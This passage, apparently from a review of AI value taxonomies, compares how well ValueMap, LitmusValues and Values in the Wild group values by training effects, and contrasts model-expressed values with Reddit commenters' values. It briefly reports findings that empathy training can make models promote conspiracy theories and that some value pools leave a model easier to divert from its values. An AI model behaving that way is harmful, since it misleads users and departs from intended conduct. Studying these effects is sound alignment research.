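| Rigor | Careful reasoning, objectivity and excellent work |
| Stewardship | The long-term welfare of society and consideration for third parties |
| Integrity | Professional norms, intellectual honesty and truth-seeking |

They considered a taxonomy good if it groups values whose training has similar effects. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is high when the values in a group are more like one another than like those in the nearest other group. Because the number and size of the groups affect this score, they compared each taxonomy with random groupings of the same sizes. The adjusted score is the number of standard deviations by which the taxonomy's score exceeds the random average.

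ValueMap scored 2.61, LitmusValues 1.62 and *Values in the Wild* 0.95. If the random scores follow a bell curve, about one random grouping in six would score at least as high as *Values in the Wild*, one in 19 at least as high as LitmusValues, and one in 220 at least as high as ValueMap. ValueMap had the highest score in all eight set-ups, although it beat LitmusValues by only 2.15 to 2.12 for the larger Olmo model with DPO.

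This is good evidence that the directions capture something general, since ValueMap came from a different list of values and a different model than the ones in the test. It isn't evidence that the other two taxonomies are bad, because neither team designed its categories to predict training effects. Huang and colleagues wanted to describe conversations, and Chiu and colleagues wanted to rank priorities.

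The borders between the four groups are much less certain than the distances between the values. When the researchers rebuilt ValueMap with Qwen-3-8B, the similarities between values correlated at 0.82 with those from Olmo, but many values moved to different groups. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.24. Schwartz warned that the borders on his circle were arbitrary, and the same is true here. The distances are therefore a better guide for developers than groups such as "attunement" or "stewardship", which are convenient labels.

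### What training effects add to the question of overlap

These results mean that two values can read alike yet have different effects in training. For example, the list of 66 includes both encouraging users' independent judgement and discouraging excessive reliance on the assistant. Their similar wording is almost no evidence that training on one would produce the other, so the developer should at least compare their directions before removing one as a duplicate.

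Liu and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer would not expect this effect from any definition of empathy.

Descriptions are still useful for finding obvious duplicates. Liu and colleagues merged these by hand before testing, so the correlation of 0.05 comes from a list without them. Embeddings could still identify "duty of honesty" and "duty to be honest" as duplicates in ValuePrism, but they seem to fail at the harder task of showing how the remaining values relate to one another.

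Similar training effects do not prove that two values are the same. Training a model to give honest feedback on creative work might also make it quicker to point out flaws that everyone else has overlooked, but only because it has become blunter. In a particular case, the model could still reply differently depending on which of the two values it followed.

The importance of this finding depends on how the developer uses the pool. A developer who retrains a model for each target, as in BaseAlign, needs to know about side effects in training. VISPA doesn't change the model's weights, but its developer could still use the finding by comparing the pool's 31 value directions instead of the values' descriptions.

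Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the model's values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values in its next reply. Models were better at returning to their values when the directions of the values in their set were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with the similarity of the values' descriptions was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

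This complicates pluralistic alignment, because a pool that represents several perspectives needs values that differ. If the result holds more widely, training such a pool into one model could make the model easier to divert from its intended behavior. That would be a reason to keep the pool outside the model's weights, as VISPA does.

It is too early to assume that the result holds more widely. The experiments used only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The 66 values come from one company's constitution and the 266 from conversations with the same company's assistant. The filtering also removed any rule if a model would refuse to write an example of breaking it, including the rules about extreme risks, so nobody knows how training on the removed rules would affect the rest.

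### What models express and what people value

The main objection to all of these taxonomies is that a list of what models express doesn't show what people value. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly, using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used Kaleido to extract values from the reasons that commenters and language models gave for their verdicts, then condensed those values into 60.

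Models and commenters shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models relied on them far more heavily. The models' top ten made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for the commenters' top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the commenters'. The commenters more often raised inclusivity, convenience and communication. The difference in variety was largest for dilemmas that divided the commenters, where a pluralistic answer would be most useful.

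Reddit users don't represent all of humanity, so the full range of human reasons is probably even wider. A pool built from model text would contain the popular values but could easily miss less common ones, especially if the developer dropped rare values. *Values in the Wild* does keep rare values such as filial piety, probably because some of Claude's users brought them up.

A list taken from models may also go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues placed 106 models on Schwartz's ten values and found that newer models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families cluster more tightly than older ones. Training the models to follow instructions also shifted their values, in ways that differed from model to model. *Values in the Wild* mostly describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet during one week in 2025, and the same method could give a different list for a later model.

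Taxonomies derived from a model's replies also risk being circular. Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues found that many of the values in its replies fit under those three headings. This finding helps someone check whether the training worked, but a developer who used those values as a pool for aligning another model would mostly be passing on Anthropic's choices.

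Values for an assistant also differ in kind from the values people argue from. For the man who asks whether to keep up his late father's mourning customs, the closest of the 66 values from the constitution is probably answering knowledgeably and respectfully within religious, spiritual and cultural frameworks. That value can guide how a model talks to him, but it doesn't give him a reason to keep the customs or let them go.
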